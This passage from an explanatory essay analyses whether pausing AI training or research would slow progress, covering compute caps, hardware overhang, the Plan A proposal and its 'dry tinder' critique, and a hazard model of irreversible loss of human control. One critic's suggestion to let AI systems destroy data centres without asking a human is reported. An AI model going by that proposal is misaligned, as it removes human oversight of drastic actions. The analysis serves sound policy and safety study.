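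The estimates cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, earlier work that a paper built on, later tests that showed a method still worked in large models, and the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the other hand, they may overstate the compute needed, because researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The biggest weakness for judging a pause is that the count gives all 36 innovations equal weight, although the Transformer mattered far more than most of the others.

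### Methods that pay off only at scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same result. Together, the innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding other papers' estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to a factor of less than 100.

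Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. Before 2017 the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest result and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the two curves gave a ratio of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and, even for an early kind of Transformer, 352 at 2023 levels. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text added another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

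Over eleven years, small runs improved a hundredfold, or about 1.5-fold a year, while frontier runs improved 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Small-scale progress was therefore a little under half of frontier progress on a logarithmic scale. That is close to the half that Barnett found by a different method, although both figures describe limits far tighter than a cap at the present frontier.

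Applying these results to frontier models is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and frontier models have many thousands of times more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also reached the opposite conclusion, that gains which grow with scale had been negligible. But it fitted curves to published results, in which compute and date rise together, so it has the same identification problem. Controlled experiments avoid this problem and are good evidence that the effect exists, but they are weaker evidence of its size at the frontier.

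If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the apparent steady progress in methods is due to growth in compute, so a calendar-time trend for methods would stop when training runs stopped growing. They say that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

It matters a great deal whether developers already know the method when the halt begins. The growing advantage of the Transformer between 2017 and 2023 came largely from larger runs and took no new discovery. A cap would suspend that kind of gain, but developers would get it back as soon as they trained a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in an appendix:

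C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. In this model, better methods help only when there is enough compute to exploit them, so methods can improve under a training cap without raising capability until the cap lifts. Suppose that A and T are both 10 when a pause begins, so C is 100, and that both would normally grow tenfold in the next year. If training is capped but research continues, A reaches 100 but T stays at 10, so C remains 100. When the cap lifts and T rises to 100, C jumps to 10,000, the same as without a pause. If research had stopped too, A would still be 10 and C would reach only 1,000.

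That result assumes researchers can find large-scale methods without large runs, which may not be possible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. Nobody would know how the gain changes with scale without testing the method at many scales.

For *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters with various changes. One change was sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier words to save work. To reach the same result as the standard method, it needed about twice as much compute in the smaller model and about the same amount in the larger one. A team that could train only the smaller model would probably have dropped it.

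They still conclude that restricting hardware can't stop all progress, because other changes helped at both model sizes. Three of these together improved efficiency 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one, so the gains that still seem achievable under a cap may also shrink as models grow.

A cap at today's frontier would leave researchers plenty of room for such tests. Laboratories don't publish how large a test has to be before they trust a method, but one outsider's guess is about a hundredth of the final run. If so, tests at the cap would be large enough to check methods for runs up to 100 times larger. At fivefold growth a year, training runs take nearly three years to grow that much. A one-year cap would therefore hardly interfere with testing, but a five-year cap would leave developers using untested methods on their first large runs.

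A long cap might also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were getting larger. Under a cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that work best at the permitted size, and some of that work might be useless once the cap ended.

### Can researchers do without compute?

A laboratory short of compute could try to compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller scale, or stopping unpromising ones sooner. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far such planning can make up for limited compute. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper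 relative to wages.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Above 1, a company can largely replace one input with the other. At zero, it needs both in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research compute. They got −0.10 when they assumed instead that what counts is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the largest model. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

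The two versions disagree because a unit of compute got much cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Its cost rose because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell.

The data are insufficient to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for that year, in which experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs used only 10. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu concede that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence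 explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and finds it unclear whether experiments must grow with frontier runs.

This dispute matters much less for a training cap than for a rule that takes research compute away. Even if research needs near-frontier experiments, a cap holds the frontier still while chips keep arriving. A laboratory whose compute grows 2.5-fold in a year could run 2.5 times as many experiments at the size of the largest permitted model, which would speed up research on models of that size. The shortage would come at the restart, when the largest run jumped in size and the same chips allowed far fewer experiments near it. Under a rule that takes research compute away, no amount of extra staff could compensate if research needs compute and staff in fixed proportions.

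AI Impacts doubts that a capped laboratory would make faster progress on methods with the staff and money it saves on large runs, and asks why the laboratory wasn't already making that progress if it could.

### Learning by building

Stein-Perlman argues that a 10^28 FLOP run goes better after a 10^27 run, because the smaller run teaches things that papers don't fully contain. His thought experiment about training a GPT-4-sized model in 2018 allows a rough estimate of this effect.

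OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If methods improve threefold a year, they improved about 80-fold between 2018 and 2022, so a model trained in 2018 with GPT-4's compute would have been about as good as one trained in 2022 with an eightieth of that compute. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a factor of 80 is a little over a year and a half of progress. The 2018 model would therefore have been roughly as good as the best that anyone could have trained around the start of 2021. A laboratory with 2022 compute and 2018 methods would have made more than half of the progress that took place between those years.

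In practice it would probably have done worse. The first widely used rules for scaling up language models, published in 2020, called for too little training text. Gundlach and colleagues note that later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the experiments behind the rules. A laboratory in 2018 lacked even those rules, and it also lacked ZeRO, a 2020 technique for spreading a large model across many chips. Barnett's figures for ZeRO are unusual in that its inventors used a negligible number of calculations but needed hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s, because they had to test how the chips worked together.

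The table separates what developers need to know by what it takes to find out.

| What developers learn | What they need | Under a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Faster ways to do the same calculation | Short tests | Continues |
| Improvements that help at any size | Small training runs | Continues |
| How to run very many chips together | A large cluster for a short time | Continues, unless the rule limits clusters |
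| How gains change with size | Runs at several sizes | Continues up to the cap |
| How a larger model fails, and what people can do with it | The larger model | Stops |

The delay from the last two rows at the restart depends on how much compute the first large run wastes. With effective compute growing 17.5-fold a year, a run that gets only half the value of its compute is about three months behind where it should be, and one that gets a quarter is about six months behind. The waste happens mostly once, because the first large run gives the laboratory the experience it missed. The laboratory could also train a model of intermediate size first, which wastes less compute but takes longer.

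### Steps that money can't shorten

Some of the delay after a restart comes from work that takes a certain amount of time no matter how much a company spends. This is partly true of training itself. Sanderson and colleagues put the training of Llama 3.1's largest model at 30.84 million hours of H100 time, which is 80 days on 16,000 chips running without a break. With ten times as many chips it would still take more than eight days, because the work doesn't divide perfectly. Debugging is harder to divide, because engineers often have to fix one fault before they can see the next. Customers also need weeks or months to discover what a model does badly, and spending more wouldn't shorten that by much.

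Suppose each generation of models builds on the one before. Without a pause, a new generation arrives every G months. At the fastest possible pace it takes s months, however much money and compute there is. After a pause of d months, the nth generation after the restart is late by at least

d − n(G − s)

Each generation wins back only G − s months, so the industry can't catch up before month dG/(G − s), counted from the start of the pause. With a 12-month pause and a generation every six months, the results are:

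| Fastest possible time for a generation | Earliest month when the delay is gone |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 |
| 4 months | 36 |
| 5 months | 72 |
| 6 months | Never |

This sets a minimum delay even if k is 1 for every input. If developers already work nearly as fast as the steps allow, they stay behind for years by almost the whole length of the pause. The cumulative-inputs model gives the same result when inputs freeze, but here it holds even with unlimited compute.

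The floor falls if developers can skip generations. A laboratory that could go straight to the model it would have had without the pause would need only one cycle of s months, and it could prepare the data and software for that cycle during the pause. Laboratories can also overlap projects. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so it evidently doesn't wait to learn everything from one model before starting the next. But a developer that skips or overlaps generations has less experience to build on, so at the restart it can trade the quality of its first model for speed.

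Much of this work can continue under a training cap. Teams can still run full cycles at the permitted size, and customers can report faults in whatever companies may still release. Under a research ban, all the unfinished steps remain to be done at the restart.

### Late entrants

People who expect a fast recovery can point to companies that began far behind and quickly caught up, the best known being DeepSeek. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta used about eleven times as many GPU-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better than DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites this as a sign that better methods can still advance capability when hardware is limited, but adds that the most effective methods DeepSeek used work best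 at scale.

Other organisations had already developed 12 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and the real share is probably higher because companies tend to cite their own work. The comparison of hours is also less impressive than it looks, because Meta had released its model only five months earlier, and methods that improve threefold a year would cut the hours by a factor of 1.6 in that time. Much of the remaining gap presumably arises because DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each word, and Meta did not. The hours also leave out DeepSeek's experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that final runs are a small part of research compute at Chinese companies, as they are at OpenAI.

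Catching up is also one reason why estimates of progress in methods differ so widely. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. For each level of a benchmark index, it tracked the least compute anyone had needed to reach that level and drew a line through the successive records. The table gives the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year.

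| Source | What falls | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | About 3 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training compute for a given time horizon | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Training compute for a given benchmark score | About 6 |
| MIRI | Least compute to match a given level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The first estimate excludes gains made after pretraining, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also puts pretraining progress at severalfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for a tenfold rate when all stages of training are counted. Epoch AI's sixfold estimate assumes that better methods help equally at every level of compute. If they help more in large runs, a developer under a cap would gain less than sixfold.

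The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of increasingly large models, all with the same design, improves about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

MIRI's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold. A reply to *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the 60× estimate is too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. It agrees that threefold is too low for this purpose.

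Unlike a frontier laboratory, the record holders were usually aiming for a level that somebody else had already reached. They could read about the methods, hire people who had used them, and train on the leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Small models trained this way get better because the large ones they learn from keep getting better, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model at a given level.

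A general pause would remove the advantage followers get from copying a leader. If a company is always nine months behind, it keeps pace only because there is always something to copy. When the leader stops, the follower can continue for about nine months before it has to make its own discoveries. The AI Futures Project's estimate that Chinese developers would reach a halted US frontier in about a year is a forecast of this kind of catch-up. The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which trail the best closed ones. A short lag shows how quickly knowledge spreads, but it is little evidence of how quickly knowledge would grow if every developer were at the same point.

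*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models followers catching up through methods and hardware that the whole field shares. According to the paper, secret data and methods specific to one company's systems would slow this catch-up, but followers would still gain in the long run as long as some progress was shared.

Late entrants show that paused laboratories could absorb outside results quickly, probably within months, but universities, exempt companies or other countries would have to keep producing and publishing those results during the halt.

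### How much of the growth in ideas would continue?

For a one-year training cap at the size of today's largest runs, with chips still arriving, k for ideas is probably between 0.6 and 0.9. About half of past progress would still have happened under far tighter limits. Known methods that work best at scale would bring gains as soon as the cap lifted. Companies could also keep collecting and cleaning data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in methods is really progress in data. k would be below 1 because distillation from better models would stop and nobody would learn how a larger model behaves. For a five-year cap, k is probably closer to 0.5, because tests at the permitted size would by then be a poor guide to the runs developers wanted to do next.

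Under a research ban, k for ideas is probably between 0.1 and 0.3 over the same year. Engineers would still cut the cost of serving customers, and safety researchers would learn about training. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research on 25 per cent of a company's compute helps capabilities as much as capability work on 5 per cent. If half of the compute normally goes to research, that 5 per cent is a tenth of the usual amount. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, methods would improve at about a third of their usual pace. The ban would preserve less of the growth if it left safety research with less compute, and more if it were badly enforced.

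When chips arrive on schedule, a full year without better methods leaves developers about five months behind at the restart. On these estimates, the one-year cap would set developers back by two weeks to two months, and the ban by four to five months. If the first large run also wasted half its compute, either delay would be about three months longer. Most of the delay would fade over the next few generations of models, as a larger research effort produced the missing methods and teams regained their experience, unless the fixed steps between generations prevented them from going faster.

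## Could AI advance faster after a pause than it would have without one?

After a pause, AI can reach every milestone late and still move between milestones faster than it would have without the pause. In the cumulative-inputs model, if research capacity doubles every year and every input keeps growing through a 12-month halt (k = 1), the capability due at month 12 arrives at month 19, and the one due at month 18 arrives at month 23.2. Both are more than five months late, but the step between them takes 4.2 months instead of six.

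By the time the month-18 capability arrives, the pause has given people who study these systems 12 extra months with the models that existed when the halt began, but 6.8 fewer months with the models that came after.

The size of the burst depends on k, the share of growth that continues during the halt. In the example, research capacity when work resumes is twice what it was when work stopped if all growth continues, 1.4 times if half does, and unchanged if none does. The burst is largest when every input keeps growing, and it then erases nearly all of the delay. If every input is frozen, there is no burst and the whole delay remains. Anyone who expects developers to erase a pause must also expect faster progress after the restart, since that is how they would make up the lost time.

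"Faster" here compares an industry that paused with one that never did, when each is at the same level of capability. On the same date, the industry that never paused would have the same chips and better models, so it would probably be advancing at least as fast. The pause changes how much computing power developers have when they reach a given level.

### Ten times as fast

If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, and developers' compute grows 100-fold during a pause, they will be ten times as fast when they resume as when they stopped. Progress that would have taken a year on the old chips would then take a little over five weeks.

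A 100-fold increase in compute would take five years if compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent trend in computing power sold. After a one-year halt, developers would have 2.5 times as much compute and would be about 1.6 times as fast, so they would need seven and a half months to make the progress that takes a year with the old stock. If growth slowed to 50 to 70 per cent of its normal rate, which seems likely in a five-year halt, the 100-fold increase would take seven to ten years.

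### The jump at the restart

One opponent in the 2023 debate on pausing AI estimated the size of the hardware overhang. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and most pause proposals did not restrict chip research. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. The opponent argued that a sudden jump when the ban ended would leave researchers little time to correct mistakes, because they find and fix faults in AI systems by trial and error. By the same argument, lifting the ban in stages would help, but the chips available for training would still improve faster than they would have without a pause.

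At that rate of improvement, a dollar buys only 15 per cent more computing power after six months and 32 per cent more after a year, so cheaper chips alone can't cause a dangerous jump after a short pause. Growth in the number of chips and better methods matter more. If effective compute normally grows 17.5-fold a year and a laboratory trains a new best model every six months, each model has about four times the effective compute of the one before. After a one-year cap on training during which methods kept improving at their usual rate, the first new model could have 17.5 times as much as its predecessor, which is twice the usual step on a logarithmic scale.

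*Against “argument from overhang risk”* responds that progress leads to further progress. A pause would reduce demand for every input and delay improvements that depend on earlier ones, and making those improvements in order may take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one. A burst of progress after a pause does harm only if developers use up the spare capacity much faster than they would have covered the same ground in normal conditions. If the last stretch before superhuman AI would have taken two years anyway, and developers can't cover it in much less than two years after a pause, people lose hardly any time with the most capable models.

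The answer depends on the shortest possible time per model generation, and that essay gives no figure for it. Four generations at six-month intervals take 24 months. If a generation takes at least five months, the four would still take at least 20 months after a restart, which supports the essay. If a generation could take three months, the four could take 12 months, half as long.

The essay also argues that anyone who thinks a pause does net harm must assume that lessons from more powerful models still apply once models become dangerous. In the 12-month example, the trade is bad only if a month with the later models is worth nearly twice as much as a month with the earlier ones. One reply to the essay accepts its logic for a complete stop in AI research but not for a cap on the largest training runs, which would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem in place. The estimates of k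 for a one-year cap are consistent with that reply's view of caps.

### A model in which pausing software backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) is an early attempt to calculate the speed of a restart. In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of the money spent on a training run, the computing power that money buys, and the efficiency of the methods. Each of the three can improve only by a fixed amount, which developers gradually use up. An explosive takeoff begins when total capability reaches 10^36 in equivalent compute, when AI can do about 90 per cent of mental work.

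Before takeoff, developers use up 0.37 per cent of what remains in each pool every tenth of a year. After takeoff begins, that rate is multiplied by 100 and divided by a delay for each pool, which represents things like the time needed to build a supercomputer. Software has the largest pool and the fastest rate of use. Its rate also rises with the fourth root of training spending, because a company can run its new model on the same chips that trained it. Spending 100 times as much yields about ten times as many copies of the model, and the author assumes that ten times as many copies do about three times as much research.

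The author tripled the rate at which companies use up the investment pool before takeoff. Without the effect of extra AI copies, this raised the maximum speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of equivalent compute a year. With the copies included, the maximum rose from 24 to 52. Almost all of the effect therefore comes from using chips to run more AI researchers.

Neither run contains a pause. The author infers that pausing software alone would have a similar effect, because takeoff always begins at the same total. If methods have contributed less to that total, money and hardware must have contributed more, so takeoff begins with more software improvement still to find and more copies of the AI to look for it. This follows from the assumptions, but the size of the effect can't be determined from the model. The author chose several constants by hand, calls the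 figures much more illustrative than predictive, and warns that the number of copies may matter much less in reality. A reader objected that the investment pool isn't fixed, because world spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years.

The author also considers only the top speed. In the model, a software pause delays the start of takeoff too, but the author leaves out what people could do with that time.

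### Plan A and dry tinder

The 2023 model shows why the worry is greatest for a pause that begins when AI systems can almost do AI research by themselves. AI could then improve itself at an accelerating pace without any new chips, which forecasters call a software-only singularity or a software-driven intelligence explosion. This might end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything.

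The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a halt at about that point. In its Plan A, a recommendation rather than a forecast, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Under the deal, progress in methods slows sharply, while companies keep buying chips and selling access to their models.

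In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson criticizes that combination. In his argument, governments halt software progress on the brink of an intelligence explosion, but compute keeps accumulating and AI systems that can use it for research already exist. The deal then breaks down without warning, and developers do the remaining research on far more chips than they would have had in 2030.

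Davidson takes his growth rates from the AI Futures Project's supplement. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. That makes roughly 100-fold growth by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would therefore last two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). The 2040 speedup is about 240 times at the low end of the supplement's range of growth rates and 1,600 times at the high end.

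He sees a second danger in the number of countries and companies that could start an explosion. Only a few would have enough chips in 2030, but that number would keep rising through the decade. Each would have reason to fear that another was about to start one, and therefore to go first.

The AI Futures Project also expects AI to advance faster after a pause. Its Daniel Kokotajlo said in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month from it in 2033. That would be about 12 times as fast, closer to the square-root rule than to Davidson's 25.

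### How far can compute shorten a year of research?

The dispute over whether a year's progress would take days, weeks or months is largely about one exponent. In the formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, compute has an exponent of 0.45 if people do the research. If AI does the research, the same chips also supply the labour, and the exponent rises to 1. The table shows the time needed under different assumptions.

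| Research speed | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute speeds up experiments only (exponent 0.45) | 46 days | 6 days |
| Square root of compute | 37 days | 4 days |
| Fivefold for each tenfold increase, as Davidson assumes | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Compute supplies experiments and researchers (exponent 1) | 4 days | 53 minutes |

The 53-minute figure is not credible because it applies a formula for modest changes in compute to changes far larger than any we have experience with. Davidson's 14-hour figure has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it depends on the fivefold gain repeating four times in a row.

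Steps of fixed length, such as training runs, also limit the speed-up. If they make up a tenth of the year, the year's progress can't take less than about 37 days, and applying Davidson's 25-fold speed-up to the other steps gives about 50 days. If they make up only a hundredth, the same speed-up gives about 18 days. AI systems might find ways around many of these delays, but they would have to find them within those few weeks.

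Sceptics doubt that an explosion would happen, because researchers would lack compute for experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* discusses this objection. Someone who accepts it has more reason to worry about a pause that lets chips pile up. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion in 2030, having 100 times as much compute by 2033 might remove the obstacle. Davidson considers this the case in which Plan A does the most harm.

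### Would the conditions hold?

Plan A only partly halts software research. Companies may look for new methods but have to publish them, and the group of countries behind the deal decides which are too dangerous to use. Plan A predicts that companies will do less of this research, since they would have to share anything they found with their rivals. Davidson points out that a country that broke the deal could apply all the banned methods at once. More research during the halt therefore makes the jump on the first day bigger but leaves fewer discoveries for the accelerated stretch afterwards.

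The compute condition is well supported inside Plan A and weakly supported elsewhere. The fivefold yearly growth is faster than any so far, since the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In Plan A, economic growth pays for it, as AI replaces most workers and output grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that broadly endorses the plan, puts growth at 30 to 60 per cent a year, which would pay for fewer chips. The review also quotes a cap in the scenario that limits growth in robot and compute production to fourfold a year. Even so, the United States would be allowed the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips in 2032, about 250 times what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A pause that began with today's models would not have this economic growth to fund the chips.

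According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's own estimate is a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be about 18 per cent within the first three. These figures may overstate the risk of a sudden end, because an impaired agreement might fail slowly and give other countries time to react.

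*Plan A by AI 2040* raises two further objections to Davidson. The first is that the speed of an explosion may matter less than how much people know about controlling AI when it starts, and this knowledge would grow during the pause. The second is that an explosion need not run at the highest possible speed, because people and AI systems both have some influence over the pace. The first objection is strong if safety research goes well during the halt. The second is weak in the situation Davidson describes, where rivals fear each other and whoever slows down risks losing.

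### Destroying the new compute

Plan A is designed to eliminate the extra compute, or dry tinder, if the deal fails. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build in a country such as Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's. New chips would also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return everyone to roughly their position before the deal, with as little bloodshed as possible.

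It would restore the old stock of chips, but developers would still have every method published during the halt. A restart would therefore be faster than one in 2030, though much slower than one with 100 times the compute.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work, because countries would have to detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, before the explosion was over or the violator had copied its models elsewhere. How serious this problem is depends on how fast progress would be (see the table above). A four-day delay would be too long if a year's progress took 14 hours, but would use up only about a tenth of the time if it took 37 days.

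Davidson mainly doubts that countries would be willing to punish a violation. Fear of retaliation discourages the use of nuclear weapons, and here it would discourage punishment, because the punishing country's own data centres would be destroyed in return. That country would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would be most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because the destruction would increase the American lead in compute. In Plan A, the United States owns 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China owns 20 per cent. Each country also keeps a reserve that its rival can't reach, and the United States owns 80 per cent of those reserves and China 8 per cent. If all other compute were destroyed, the American lead would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. Davidson's possible remedy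 is to let reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without asking a human.

Kokotajlo replies that the cost is deliberate, because governments should be able to stop something they fear more than economic ruin but should not be tempted to destroy data centres over a tariff. He concedes that a new American president might call everyone's bluff and start an intelligence explosion while other governments were too unsure to act. He still thinks that would be better than no deal, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and other governments would have judged the danger tolerable. This answers the objection that Plan A is worse than doing nothing, but not the objection that AI would advance faster after the restart.

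### Pausing the chips instead

Davidson prefers the opposite plan, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let capability rise slowly through better methods. If the deal broke down, rivals could not speed up sharply at once, because they would first have to build data centres and factories, which would take a year or more.

He admits that growth through chips is probably safer in one respect. Companies with plenty of compute can run large models that write out their reasoning in readable words, while companies with little might turn to more efficient designs whose reasoning nobody can follow. He is unsure which plan is better overall but would start with software, because governments could add chips later if it went badly but would find it very hard to scrap data centres that people had come to depend on.

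Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative and said he would be happy with it. He still prefers growth in chips because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and he suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI rather than more of the same kind. Extra compute would also let companies use safer methods that are less efficient. If a safe technique were ten times less efficient, an industry whose compute grew tenfold in a year or two could make up the difference in that time, while an industry with fixed compute would slow down tenfold.

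Some critics of Plan A would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, destroying many existing chips, the factories and the machines that make the most advanced ones. A restart would then be very slow, since governments could see anyone rebuilding factories long before the first chips came out. But hidden projects would be harder to outpace. If a government secretly kept 100,000 chips under Plan A, it would have about 0.002 per cent of the American allowance in 2032, and projects in the open could stay far ahead of it. If few other chips existed, a hidden project that made methods ten or 100 times as efficient over a decade might be the first to automate AI research.

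## Is a pause worth anything if the lost time is made up?

Suppose developers pause for two years and then jump straight to the capability they would have reached without the pause. AI Impacts asks how much better it would be to reach that capability on the same date through steady progress. With steady progress, people get some time with each new model, and governments, standard-setters and auditors can adjust to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. With the jump, people get two years with the old models and no time with the ones in between.

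Some of what people achieve during a halt lasts after the restart. Tests for dangerous behaviour still work, laws stay in force, and inspectors keep their training. But if developers later make up the lost time, the pause gives safety researchers no extra months. If a milestone arrives in January 2030 with or without the halt, a safety team working at a constant pace will have done the same amount of research by then. The halt helps only if people do things they would not otherwise have done by 2030, such as moving staff and chips from capability research to safety, or agreeing to inspections that no company would have accepted during a race. OpenAI did a little of this in its September 2026 halt, when some researchers moved to safety work.

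### Two sources of danger

Gan also calculates how a pause changes the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The calculation uses the same 18-month scenario, which runs from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and assumes a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe over that period at full speed. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are the AI Futures Project's judgements from a worked example. Gan's results, which come from a single-author working paper, show what those judgements imply in one model and are not estimates of the real risk.

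Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386, and 40 per cent to 0.511.

State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up month by month, because a model that is in use for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each unit of capability gained. The distinction comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls the second kind "transition risk". Gan combines the two as

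hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, h is the state hazard per month, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability. Multiplying k by the speed of progress gives the step hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion, so adding 0.69 to S halves them both.

If nobody learns anything about safety, slowing down raises the total risk. Each model is in use for longer, so the total state hazard rises. The total step hazard stays the same because developers still go from the same starting point to the same end point.

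### What safety research adds

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so Gan infers it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. The group thinks a government cap on each company's risk would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. During the pause, safety research continues on its usual 5 per cent of compute, but compute stops growing, so every later milestone comes a year late.

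For the risk to end up at 40 per cent, each month of safety research has to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Twelve months of research then cut that hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and waiting with the first model adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511. Assuming a fall to 40 per cent therefore sets the value of safety research, and that figure applies to a pause whose lost time is not made up later.

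Gan then models a 12-month pause that starts six weeks into the period. Compute keeps growing during the pause, and the laboratory moves its capability research compute to safety, so safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Afterwards the laboratory works at full speed with its larger stock of compute and reaches the final milestone between five and six months late, with a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe. If the laboratory instead pauses at the start and then keeps to its old pace, so that every milestone stays a year late, the probability is 15 per cent. Making up about half of the lost time therefore loses only five of the 60 percentage points by which the year's delay reduces the risk.

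The result is similar in two other versions of the scenario. In one, stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive. In the other, half of all safety knowledge becomes useless as models improve. Catching up then takes away two to five points.

Gan's figures also give a rough estimate for a pause after which developers make up all the lost time. A year of safety research at 2.16 times the usual speed adds about 1.2 more to S than a normal year would, which cuts the hazard of every later model by about 70 per cent even if no milestone comes late. The probability of catastrophe would then be about 34 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if every milestone stays a year late. In this model, about two thirds of the 60-point benefit comes from moving compute to safety research and about a third from the delay.

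The benefit depends heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. If the research is a quarter as productive, the pause lowers the probability by 21 points instead of 55. The benefit also requires that safety knowledge gained from the models available during the pause apply to AI that outperforms every expert. Compute for safety can also be freed up without a pause. Gan finds that moving it from customers to safety, while capability research continues as before, lowers the probability by 29 points and causes no delay.

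### A pause that teaches nothing

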